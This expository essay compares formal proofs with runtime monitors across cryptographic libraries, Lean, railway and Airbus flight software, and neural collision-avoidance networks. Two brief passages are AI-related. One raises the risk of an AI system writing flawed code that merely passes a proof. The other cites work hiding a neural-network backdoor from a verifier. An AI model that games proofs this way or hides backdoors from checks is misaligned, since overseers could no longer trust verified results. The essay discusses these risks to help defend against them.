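The easiest to follow concerns ML-KEM, a standard way for two computers to agree on a secret key. ML-KEM shrinks certain numbers to d bits and later expands them again, which involves dividing by 2ᵈ and rounding. To round a division to the nearest whole number, one adds half the divisor first and then rounds down. The specification instead added 1,664, which is the right amount for the shrinking step. With d = 4, expanding 0 should give 0:

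correct: (0 + 8) / 16, rounded down, is 0
specification: (0 + 1,664) / 16 = 104

The code that users run has the correct formula. In a similar error, the specification of encryption left out a conversion step that the code performs. In the remaining case the post describes, a proof included an intermediate statement that numbers from 0 to 4,095 fit in a single bit.

A full run of the proof checker would have caught all three, because correct code cannot match a wrong specification and no sound checker accepts a false statement. But the build settings made the checker accept the relevant modules without checking them. In the case of the single bit, the build skipped the module because it was on a list of slow ones that are skipped by default. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated job that turned on the full check. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed these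 modules as verified for correctness.

Bhargavan replied that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any proposed change. That seems inconsistent with these settings, unless "reverify" includes runs that accept some proofs without checking them.

Symbolic Software sells audits and was openly quarrelling with Cryspen, which had blocked its account, so its tone calls for some caution. The errors are easy to confirm with arithmetic. Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still largely holds despite the three errors in the post, because the code that users run was right each time. But Kobeissi's complaint matters more to a team that wants to drop a test or a runtime check, because a "yes" in the status table stood for a proof that nobody had checked, and the next change to the code could have introduced a real fault without any proof failing.

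Kobeissi also compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. Developers managed these failures better when they were more systematic about documenting what was proved, running the proofs automatically and describing the proofs' scope.

Translating code into the proof language is another weak point. libcrux's developers use a tool called hax to convert Rust into F*, the language of their proofs. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five deliberately flawed implementations of standard algorithms. Each one compiles, passes its functional tests and goes through hax without a warning. Nobody has reported such a trick in real code, but the possibility is a concern for anyone who accepts verified code from strangers or from an AI system that only has to make the proof pass.

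### When the proof checker is wrong

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which uses a bug to make Lean accept a false argument of only a few lines. The theorem is true, and Anthropic had announced a genuine Lean proof of 13 million lines.

Lean has two descriptions of a function that cuts a piece out of a text. One is a logical definition, which Lean uses in proofs, and the other is compiled code, which runs faster. When a program asked for one byte at an astronomically distant position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole original text. A Lean user can have compiled code settle a step of a proof, through a feature called native_decide. The argument went as follows:

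1. By the logical definition, the piece is empty.
2. By the compiled code, the same piece is not empty.
3. An empty text therefore equals a text that is not empty, which is a contradiction.
4. Any statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

All stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the bug. The developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The correction is in version 4.34.0-rc1.

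Trail of Bits stresses that the kernel, the small core of Lean that checks each logical step, was not at fault. native_decide adds the result of the compiled code as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. A standard Lean command lists the axioms behind any theorem, and it showed the added axiom in this case. Anyone who relies on a Lean proof should run that command and either reject proofs that use native_decide or accept the compiler as part of the trusted computing base.

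A second checker defends against faults in the kernel itself, like the four that Lean's developers fixed earlier in 2026. Besides the original kernel in C++, Lean has independent ones in Rust and in Lean itself, and a public site hosts them for comparison. If two kernels disagree, at least one is wrong, as with Csmith's compilers. Two kernels can still share a mistake, for instance if both follow the same faulty description of the logic, but an attacker then has to find a fault that both share.

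Independent kernels would not have stopped the false argument about Fermat unless someone had set them to reject extra axioms, because each takes its axioms as given. They also cannot check whether a theorem states what people intended. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted a 17.4-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13 per cent) that OpenAI published with its AI-written mathematics papers did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Such mismatches are far more common than any known kind of kernel fault. For software, this means that a person should read the theorem before anyone relies on its proof to remove a check.

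### Correct code and broken mathematics

Encryption software has an assumption that can fail without any bug in the code, the specification or the proof checker. A proof about HACL* or libcrux shows that the code computes the function that a standard describes. Whether that function keeps a secret is a separate question, and the usual answer is another conditional:

if nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem in a realistic amount of time, then nobody can read the message without the key.

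For widely used methods, nobody has proved the "if" part. Cryptographers believe it because many people have tried to solve the problems and failed.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name any algorithm and are withholding their methods. They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public. They also said the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards agency, such as ML-KEM, because these rest on different mathematics.

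On 2 December, three US federal bodies reported no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from the National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

Only a small group of people knows which algorithms are affected, so the developers of a verified library cannot tell whether it uses one of them. If it does, every proof that the code matches its standard remains valid, and testers could run the code a hundred million times without seeing anything wrong.

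A runtime monitor would not help either. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages and work on them later on another computer, while the sender's and receiver's machines behave normally. Only researchers who keep attacking the mathematics can check this assumption, and Anthropic and OpenAI give that as their reason for testing whether their models can attack it. Users can prepare by making algorithms easy to replace, or by combining two that rest on unrelated problems, so that an attacker has to solve both. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

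## Aircraft and train control: software that was proved and still monitored

Railway engineers have relied on proofs for safety-critical software since the 1990s, and Airbus has used them for flight controls since the early 2000s. The proofs replaced work done before a system entered service, such as testing each routine separately. Both industries kept their runtime monitors, which guard mainly against faults the proofs don't cover, such as a processor that adds incorrectly.

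### Line 14 and the B method

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 as the city's first driverless line. Matra Transport International developed the line's safety-critical software for RATP, the operator, using the *B method*. In B, engineers write a specification in mathematical notation and turn it into a program step by step. At each step, called a *refinement*, they prove that the new version does only what the previous one allows.

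Suppose the software has to choose a free platform at a terminus with four platforms. The specification requires only that the chosen platform is outside the set of occupied ones, and leaves open how to find it. In the first refinement, the engineer replaces the set with an array of four entries, each of which is true if a train is at that platform. In the second, the engineer writes a loop that starts at platform 1 and moves on to the next platform while the entry is true. The B tools then generate a proof obligation for the loop, which is roughly:

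if at least one platform is free and the array matches the set, the loop stops at a platform outside the set.

If all four platforms were occupied, the loop would run past the end of the array, so the proof has a precondition that at least one platform is free, as in SPARK. The proof obligation also covers the result, so a loop that stopped at an occupied platform would fail the proof even though it would pass every runtime check in Ada.

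According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023), the B models for line 14 had more than 110,000 lines. They became about 87,000 lines of Ada, and the engineers proved about 29,000 obligations, or one for every three lines of Ada.

These proofs replaced unit tests by checking that a routine meets its specification for every input, not just the inputs a tester chooses. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Method B and the software production process* explains that B projects do not need unit tests but still need integration tests when the software is combined with the hardware. Those tests can reveal that a sensor or brake does not behave as the specification assumes, which no proof about the program can do.

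More than ten years after the opening, the software was still in version 1.0 and nobody had found a bug in it.

### A processor that checks its own arithmetic

The B proofs assume that the compiler translates the program correctly and that the processor executes it correctly, so Line 14 runs its safety-critical software on a *coded processor*, which checks every computation while the trains are running. Dolle (2007), an engineer at Siemens, explains that the coded processor protects against errors in computing, while B protects against errors in the program's design.

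The coded processor stores each number with some extra information, so that a wrong result rarely looks like a valid one. In a simplified version, it multiplies each number by 97 and adds a *signature*, a small number that belongs to that variable. Let x be 3 with signature 5, and let y be 4 with signature 11:

x is stored as 97 × 3 + 5 = 296
y is stored as 97 × 4 + 11 = 399
x + y is stored as 296 + 399 = 695

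Dividing 695 by 97 gives 7, the correct sum, and a remainder of 16, which is the sum of the two signatures. A separate tool works out the expected remainder from the source code before the system enters service. If the compiler produces a subtraction instead of an addition, the result is 399 − 296 = 103, which leaves a remainder of 6. If the program fetches a different variable with signature 20 instead of y, the remainder is 25. If a single bit of 695 flips in memory, the number changes by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 97, so the remainder changes.

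A random number would pass this test one time in 97, so real systems use a much larger multiplier. They also change the signatures each cycle, which exposes a value left over from an earlier one. When a remainder is wrong, a separate device cuts off the outputs and the train brakes.

The coded processor cannot detect a design error. If the program routed a train to an occupied platform, the processor would carry out the instruction and every remainder would still be correct. So line 14's record, unlike the Therac-20's, is good evidence about the software itself, but it is no guide to how often the hardware fails.

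A verified compiler such as CompCert could do part of the job, but proofs about software cannot prevent memory bits from flipping. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* notes the same limit for later platform-door controllers, whose proof guarantees correct behaviour only "in absence of failure of its components".

### Astrée and the flight-control code

Airbus applied proof to a narrower question, whether software could have runtime errors such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. Astrée, a static analysis tool from the École normale supérieure (ENS) in Paris, tries to prove that a C program has no such errors. ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 the tool proved this automatically for the A340's primary flight-control software, analysing 132,000 lines of C in 1 hour and 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. From January 2004 the researchers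 extended Astrée to handle the A380's flight-control code.

Like the eBPF verifier, Astrée computes ranges that contain every value a variable could take. Flight-control code makes this difficult because it runs in a loop for hours and feeds its results back into the next calculation. For example, a filter that smooths a sensor reading x might compute many times a second:

new y = 0.5 × old y + x

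If x stays between −1 and 1 and y starts at 0, y always stays between −2 and 2, because halving a number in that range and adding x gives another number in that range. Such a range is called an invariant. Without it, a tool that follows the largest possible value of y through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on never finishes, and one that gives up has to report that y might overflow. Astrée has special methods for finding the invariants of such filters.

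When Astrée cannot prove an operation safe, it raises an alarm. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, two Airbus engineers, Souyris and Delmas, insist on reducing false alarms to zero. This standard is strict but sensible, because an unexplained alarm might be a real error and, like an unproved check in SPARK, could undermine the results for code that runs later. Astrée's false alarms take up engineers' time before the aircraft flies, but unlike a runtime monitor's, they cannot disturb a flight.

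The proof also depends on assumptions about the environment, including the size of integers, the range of the inputs and the longest time the program will run (Feret, 2013, slides). Running time matters because some values, like the millisecond counter in the SPARK example, overflow unless someone restarts the computer in time.

Astrée can replace the manual search for runtime errors by reviewers and testers, but it does not show that the aircraft responds correctly to the pilot. For some of the A380's software, Airbus also used another tool, Caveat, to prove that individual C functions match their specifications. As on line 14, those proofs replaced unit tests.

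### Two channels in one computer

Airbus still builds a runtime monitor into each flight-control computer. Each computer has two channels, each with its own processor and memory. The *command channel* calculates how far to move a control surface, such as the elevator on the tail, which raises or lowers the nose. The *monitoring channel* repeats the calculation with separately written software and compares the results. If the results differ by too much for too long, the computer stops controlling the surface and another computer takes over.

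The two results rarely match exactly, because the channels read the sensors at slightly different moments. Suppose Airbus allowed a difference of 1 degree for up to a tenth of a second. If one channel calculated 2.0 degrees and the other 2.1, the computer would keep running. If a fault made the command channel output 10 degrees, the computer would switch off after a tenth of a second. A stricter limit would stop the wrong command sooner, but it would also switch off more computers that were working correctly.

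The B proof, the coded processor and the pair of channels each deal with different faults:

| Fault | B proof | Coded processor | Command and monitoring channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program does not match its specification | Rules it out | Misses it | Catch it unless both programs have the same error |
| The compiler mistranslates the program | Misses it | Catches it | Catch it unless it affects both programs alike |
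| A bit flips in one processor | Misses it | Almost always catches it | Catch it if the channels compare the affected value |
| The specification is wrong | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it if both programs follow the same specification |
| A sensor sends plausible but false data | Misses it | Misses it | Miss it if both channels accept the same data |

A correct specification can deal with false sensor data by requiring the software to compare readings from several sensors and discard any that doesn't match the others. Airbus had done this on the A330, but its rule did not cover every case.

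### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight computers with data such as airspeed and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down before that happens.

One of the three units began to send short bursts of false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to spikes in the angle of attack and pitched the aircraft down, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011). At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Investigators quoted by FlightGlobal said the command lasted less than two seconds, but the forces threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second,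 weaker pitch-down followed nearly three minutes later.

The computers did have a filter for false readings. Somewhat simplified, it followed these rules:

1. Compare the three angles with their median, and normally use the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
2. If an angle suddenly strays far from the median, keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the angle is still wrong after a full second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
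4. Otherwise, go back to the current average when the 1.2 seconds are over.

The filter handles a single short spike because the reading returns to normal before the 1.2 seconds are over, and it handles a long one by rejecting the unit. It fails when a brief spike is followed by a second one 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers go back to the current readings. If the true angle is 2 degrees and both spikes read 50, the computers average 2 and 50 to get 26 degrees, which looks like a severe stall.

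The ATSB considered the algorithm generally very effective. In more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, this was the only known case in which the gap led to a pitch-down. The investigators never found the cause of the spikes. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes their conclusion that a "rare type of internal or external trigger event" probably set them off.

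The A340's computers had the same gap, and Astrée had proved the absence of runtime errors in A340 software five years earlier. Even if the version it analysed contained this algorithm, the proof was correct, because averaging 2 and 50 does not cause an overflow and the unit can legitimately send an angle of 50 degrees.

A different proof could have exposed the problem. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one of the three units cannot affect it, as ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011) records. Written as a theorem, this is roughly:

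if at least two units are right, the angle that the computers use stays close to the true one.

An attempt to prove this for the old algorithm would have failed, with two spikes 1.2 seconds apart as the counterexample, but only if the engineers had assumed that the faulty unit could send any sequence of values. If they had assumed that spikes come one at a time, which probably seemed reasonable, the proof would have succeeded and the aircraft would still have pitched down.

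### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 with 124 people on board, was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air when its nose dropped. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident record, republished by the unofficial site NTSB Reports (2025), lists minor injuries to 18 passengers and four flight attendants. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet of altitude and landed safely in Tampa.

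AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that the airline traced the fault to the second of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) and replaced it. A notice from the French investigators, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

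Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. In an alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), Airbus narrowed the problem to one type of computer, ELAC B, running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier versions on the same hardware were not affected, so airlines had to return to version L103+ before the next flight. They could load the old software or swap both computers, a job of about three working hours.

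Around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, which FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes as half the world's A320-family fleet. Airbus (2025) reported that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change. About 550 aircraft in the United States may have needed it, at an estimated labour cost of $255 each, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026).

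*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can make a computer vulnerable to radiation. A single energetic particle can flip a bit in a memory cell or a processor, which can turn a stored 2 into 66. Airliners do not use radiation-hardened processors, which are bigger and slower, so they depend mainly on redundancy. For example, when three channels do the same calculation, two working channels outvote a faulty third.

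Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear, where the program kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If one copy changed, the program restored it from the other two and recorded the event. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that lacked enough protection of this kind and that the other channel did not cross-check. This is an experienced engineer's guess, and Airbus has not published the details.

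Nobody has confirmed the radiation explanation either. Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* quotes researchers at the University of Surrey, who found that the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude that day. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system remain a possible cause, since they strike all the time. In the summer of 2026 the NTSB's investigation was still open, and its record described the ELAC's software design only as a "possible contributing factor". In July the European regulator, EASA, used similar words about a malfunction of the computer in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which did not mention radiation.

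If Airbus is right, proving that L104's code matched its specification would not have helped, because the proof would have assumed that memory keeps what the program stores in it. Ordinary tests on the real computer would probably have missed the weakness too, since bits rarely flip during a test on the ground. A team could prove that the software tolerates any single flipped bit, but only if its model of the machine includes such flips.

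### Where the rules accept a proof

Regulators expect aircraft software to meet DO-178C, a standard that is stricter for software whose failure could do more harm, so aircraft makers cannot decide by themselves which tests to drop. The standard's 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how a proof can count as evidence.

Under DO-333, a proof can replace many reviews of the requirements, design and source code. It can also replace tests that check individual functions against their detailed requirements. In return, the team has to justify that its method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. The team also has to state and justify every assumption behind the analysis, a requirement close to the declaration of limitation that the Ariane inquiry recommended in 1996.

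Testers normally measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and this reveals code that no requirement calls for. A team that replaces tests with proof has to look for such code another way. It also has to show that its requirements are complete, so that a function like the pump controller that always returns 0 does not pass verification.

A proof about source code doesn't show that the compiled program has the same property. Under DO-333, the team must either show that compilation preserves the property or test the compiled program. Whatever it has proved, it must also run tests on the type of computer the aircraft will use, to check that the software meets its high-level requirements. The remaining tests are therefore much like those that B projects keep.

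DO-333 covers evidence gathered before the flight. The certification rules for whole systems determine whether the aircraft needs a second channel or a backup computer. In Europe and the United States, these rules require any catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to be extremely improbable, which in practice means about once in a billion flight hours or less. They also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so the manufacturer has to assume that any one component will fail, however unlikely it thinks that is.

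Under this rule, AECL would have had to add independent protection to the Therac-25 even if the company's tiny failure probabilities had been well founded. The rule sometimes makes manufacturers guard against failures that will never happen, but it does not depend on anyone having thought of every cause. The designers of the A330's filter had not thought of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so any probability they calculated would have left that case out.

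Under the rule, a proof generally can't justify removing a backup for a function whose failure could destroy the aircraft. A proof shows that the program is correct, but the computer running it can still break, so something else has to detect the failure and take over.

### When the monitor does the harm

Critics of this approach can point out that every monitor is another component that engineers have to design, test and maintain, and that it can fail too. The aviation cases support this objection. The function that pushed the nose down on Qantas flight 72 was a protection against stalling, in effect a runtime monitor with the power to override the flight path, and its false alarm caused the injuries. Airbus had also designed the L104 update to reduce the risk of losing control in flight, and JetBlue's aircraft seems to have pitched down during a switch between computers, which is part of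 the system for surviving faults.

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack seemed too high, and the function relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died. The single-failure rule depends on a judgement of how bad a failure would be. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as less than catastrophic, so the rule did not require the company to compare two sensors.

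These accidents are a strong argument against giving a monitor great power on little evidence, but a weaker one against monitors in general, because the damage depends on what the monitor does when it is wrong. The coded processor on line 14 stops the train, so a false alarm delays passengers. An aircraft in flight can't safely stop, so its monitors can only hand control to another system, which must be working. On Ariane 501, the spare unit had already shut down. A monitor that only compares two channels also requires less trust than one that moves the elevator itself.

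After Qantas 72, Airbus kept the stall protection and repaired the filter that feeds it. In 2025 it instead withdrew the new software, L104, and airlines lost whatever protection it had added. Withdrawing it was probably right, since the older version had a long service record and the newer one could, in the worst case, break the aircraft. Daniels assumes that Airbus will bring the function back in a form that withstands flipped bits. EASA's July 2026 directive would allow this, since it lets airlines install later ELAC versions that Airbus approves.

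## Neural networks for collision avoidance: a proof about the network and a monitor for the flight

The filter that failed on Qantas flight 72 followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could read them and find the gap. Nobody can do that with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers have still proved properties of such networks, and the best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

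ACAS Xu receives data about a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and issues one of five pieces of advice every second: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up about 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. The previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs.

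A team can check a table entry by entry, but a network also gives advice for every point between the entries, so it can be wrong at points nobody has tested.

### How a verifier searches a network

Each unit in a network of this kind adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or 0 if it is not, so the unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output follows a straight-line formula, which standard methods handle easily. The difficulty is that each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

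Two units are few enough to check by hand. Suppose a tiny network takes the intruder's distance x, from 0 to 4 miles, and computes a score y for one piece of advice:

a = max(0, x − 1)
b = max(0, x − 3)
y = a − 2b

The engineers want to prove that the score never exceeds 2. There are four combinations:

| Unit a | Unit b | Distances where this happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0 to 1 | 0 |
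| On | Off | 1 to 3 | x − 1, at most 2 |
| On | On | 3 to 4 | 5 − x, at most 2 |
| Off | On | None | None |

The score stays at or below 2 in every row, so the table is a proof. If the engineers had asked for a limit of 1.5, a distance of 3 in the second row would have been a counterexample, because it produces a score of 2. They could have confirmed this by running the network on that input.

Real verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating ranges first, much as the eBPF verifier does. Here a is at most 3 and b is at least 0, so the score is at most 3, which doesn't settle the question. The verifier then splits on unit b alone, which leaves two cases to check instead of four. If b is off, the distance is at most 3, so a is at most 2, and so is the score. If b is on, the distance is at least 3, so a must be on too, and the score is 5 − x, which is at most 2.

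*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied a more elaborate version of this idea to the ACAS Xu networks. After the tool had split on about 10 per cent of the units, the ranges often determined the states of all the others.

### From hours to seconds

Earlier tools could handle only very small networks, for example with 10 to 20 units in a single layer. Katz and colleagues tested ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

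| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
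| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample was an input for which the network's output differed from the original table, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property was false for 35 networks, but the fault lay in the property. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice for a distant, slow intruder, whereas the networks favour repeating their previous advice, a bias that was judged acceptable.

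Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13. The 2026 competition set 186 ACAS Xu tasks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools answered all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. PyRAT, one of the three, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 tasks, although it ran on a machine with a graphics processor. Another, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in two months.

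Verifiers can also handle much larger networks if the property is narrow enough. The overall winner in both years, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Each property is that small changes to one picture, in some cases to a single pixel, cannot alter its label. The proofs do not cover new pictures from the camera.

The same tool proved only 123 of 200 properties of two small vision transformers, each with around 70,000 parameters. A network's structure and the range of inputs can therefore matter more than its size. Large language models are also transformers but are much larger, and nobody has a comparable proof for one.

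### When the verifier is wrong

A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of those transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be better at verifying transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, and a false "proved" would rarely be caught on these because the people who set them had removed most cases with a known counterexample.

Rounding is one way for a verifier to go wrong. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, while a running network rounds after every step. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computer cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216, so the order of the same calculation changes the answer:

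(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Another processor or software library may add the numbers in a different order. A proof that relies on the exact answer, 1, does not cover a machine that gets 0.

Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that, because of rounding in their tool, its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be correct. In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard of MIT showed that this type of weakness mattered in practice. They took pictures that a verifier had barely certified as robust and found altered versions within the certified range that the network misclassified. A year later Dániel Zombori and colleagues used very large weights to hide from a verifier a backdoor that was present when the network ran.

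One fix is to widen every range enough to include all possible rounding errors. PyRAT does this, but in 2026 its developers guaranteed it only on CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so some of its fast results may lack this protection.

The competition's organisers have also tightened their rules. Until 2026 a counterexample could miss the stated conditions by a small margin, so one tool could prove a property while another claimed to refute it, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet the conditions exactly, and a fixed version of standard software computes the output. If that output misses the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that the standard software rounds too, so the closest cases still have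 no answer that holds on every machine.

Some verifiers still often give wrong answers. In the main part of the 2026 competition, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. Vibecheck and PyRAT gave none that anyone detected. On a set of 60 tasks that includes deliberately hidden counterexamples, even α,β-CROWN was wrong once. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Keel does for eBPF. Until then, a team that wants to remove a monitor because of a verifier's proof should at least repeat the proof with an unrelated verifier and find out whether the proof covers rounding on the machine that will run the network.

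### Good advice and a collision

A proof that the network gives the right advice is still some way from a proof that the aircraft will not collide. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, make the general point that a proved property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone connects it to the requirements of the whole system. For ACAS Xu, there are three separate claims:

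| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The network gives the right advice for a given set of inputs | Proved for many sets, refuted for others |
| The aircraft avoids a collision if it follows the advice | Refuted for the full range of speeds, proved in restricted cases |
| The sensors and the other aircraft behave as the model says | Assumed |

The second claim needs a *closed-loop* analysis, which follows the aircraft as each turn changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted one in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, a drone that follows advice instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

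Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. For each way two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, their program calculated where both could have been a second earlier. It kept only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the collision, then went back another second. If it reached a state where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, about 10 nautical miles apart, it had found a complete path to a collision.

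Rounding each network's inputs to a grid kept the number of states finite, so the program could run the network on every grid point. Running the network directly also avoids the rounding errors of ordinary verifiers. The program usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks, without the grid, also produced collisions from the same starting points.

In one case, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone. The drone turns as soon as the intruder comes into range, but too late. A longer range might solve this. In a more worrying case, the drone is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advice turns it back into it.

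Random testing could easily have missed such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 14 out of 15 sets of that size would contain no collision.

They did prove the drone safe at speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies to the version with rounded inputs and checks for collisions only once a second. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, they found a collision when the drone used the original networks.

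There are other closed-loop proofs, also for restricted cases. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) presents two simplified open-source systems for researchers to analyse, because parts of the real system were not public. Bak and Tran report that a safety proof for one of them, HorizontalCAS, took 227 hours of processor time even though both aircraft had fixed speeds. For systems that advise climbing or descending, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) notes that earlier researchers had proved safety in some special cases and disproved it in others. Its own method gives results for an unlimited time horizon.

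This work shows that a network can pass many proofs about its advice and still steer its aircraft into another. All of it concerns prototypes and simplified systems, so it doesn't show that a current collision-avoidance product is unsafe. No proof made in advance can establish the third claim, because the pilot of the other aircraft can always decide to turn.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

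*Runtime assurance* is a design that keeps a system safe without a proof about its most complex part. A simple, well-understood monitor can replace the complex controller's output with a safe one. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Zheng and colleagues recommend for vehicles and robots that rely on large AI models. It works as follows:

1. The complex controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
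2. The monitor works out which states the vehicle could reach before a backup controller could take over.
3. If the backup could keep the vehicle safe from all of those states, the command goes through.
4. If not, the switch gives control to the backup, which engineers have proved safe from any state where it might take over.
5. Once the vehicle is well clear of danger, the switch may return control to the complex controller.

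A Simplex monitor only has to check whether the backup could still keep the system safe. It doesn't have to compute the correct command, as an Airbus monitoring channel does.

The monitor must therefore switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a collision. Suppose a drone flies towards a wall at 20 metres per second and the backup can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 5 seconds and 50 metres to stop. If the monitor takes a reading every 0.1 seconds and needs up to 0.1 seconds to process it, the drone can travel another 4 metres before braking starts. The engineers must therefore set the switching limit at 54 metres or more from the wall. If they forgot the delay and set the limit at 50 metres, the drone could hit the wall at nearly 6 metres per second.

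A larger margin protects against more errors but causes more false alarms, because the backup takes over in situations the network would have handled well. An aircraft's backup also needs a manoeuvre that stays safe while the other aircraft keeps moving.

The theorem about the drone is roughly:

if the monitor switches in time and the backup brakes as modelled, the drone stops before the wall, whatever the network does.

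The proof depends on a condition that includes the monitor, so removing the monitor also removes the proof's guarantee. In SPARK, by contrast, the proof makes the runtime check redundant.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University introduced in 2014, derives a monitor's conditions from the safety proof. When engineers choose the conditions by judgement instead, they may monitor the wrong quantity or set the wrong limit.

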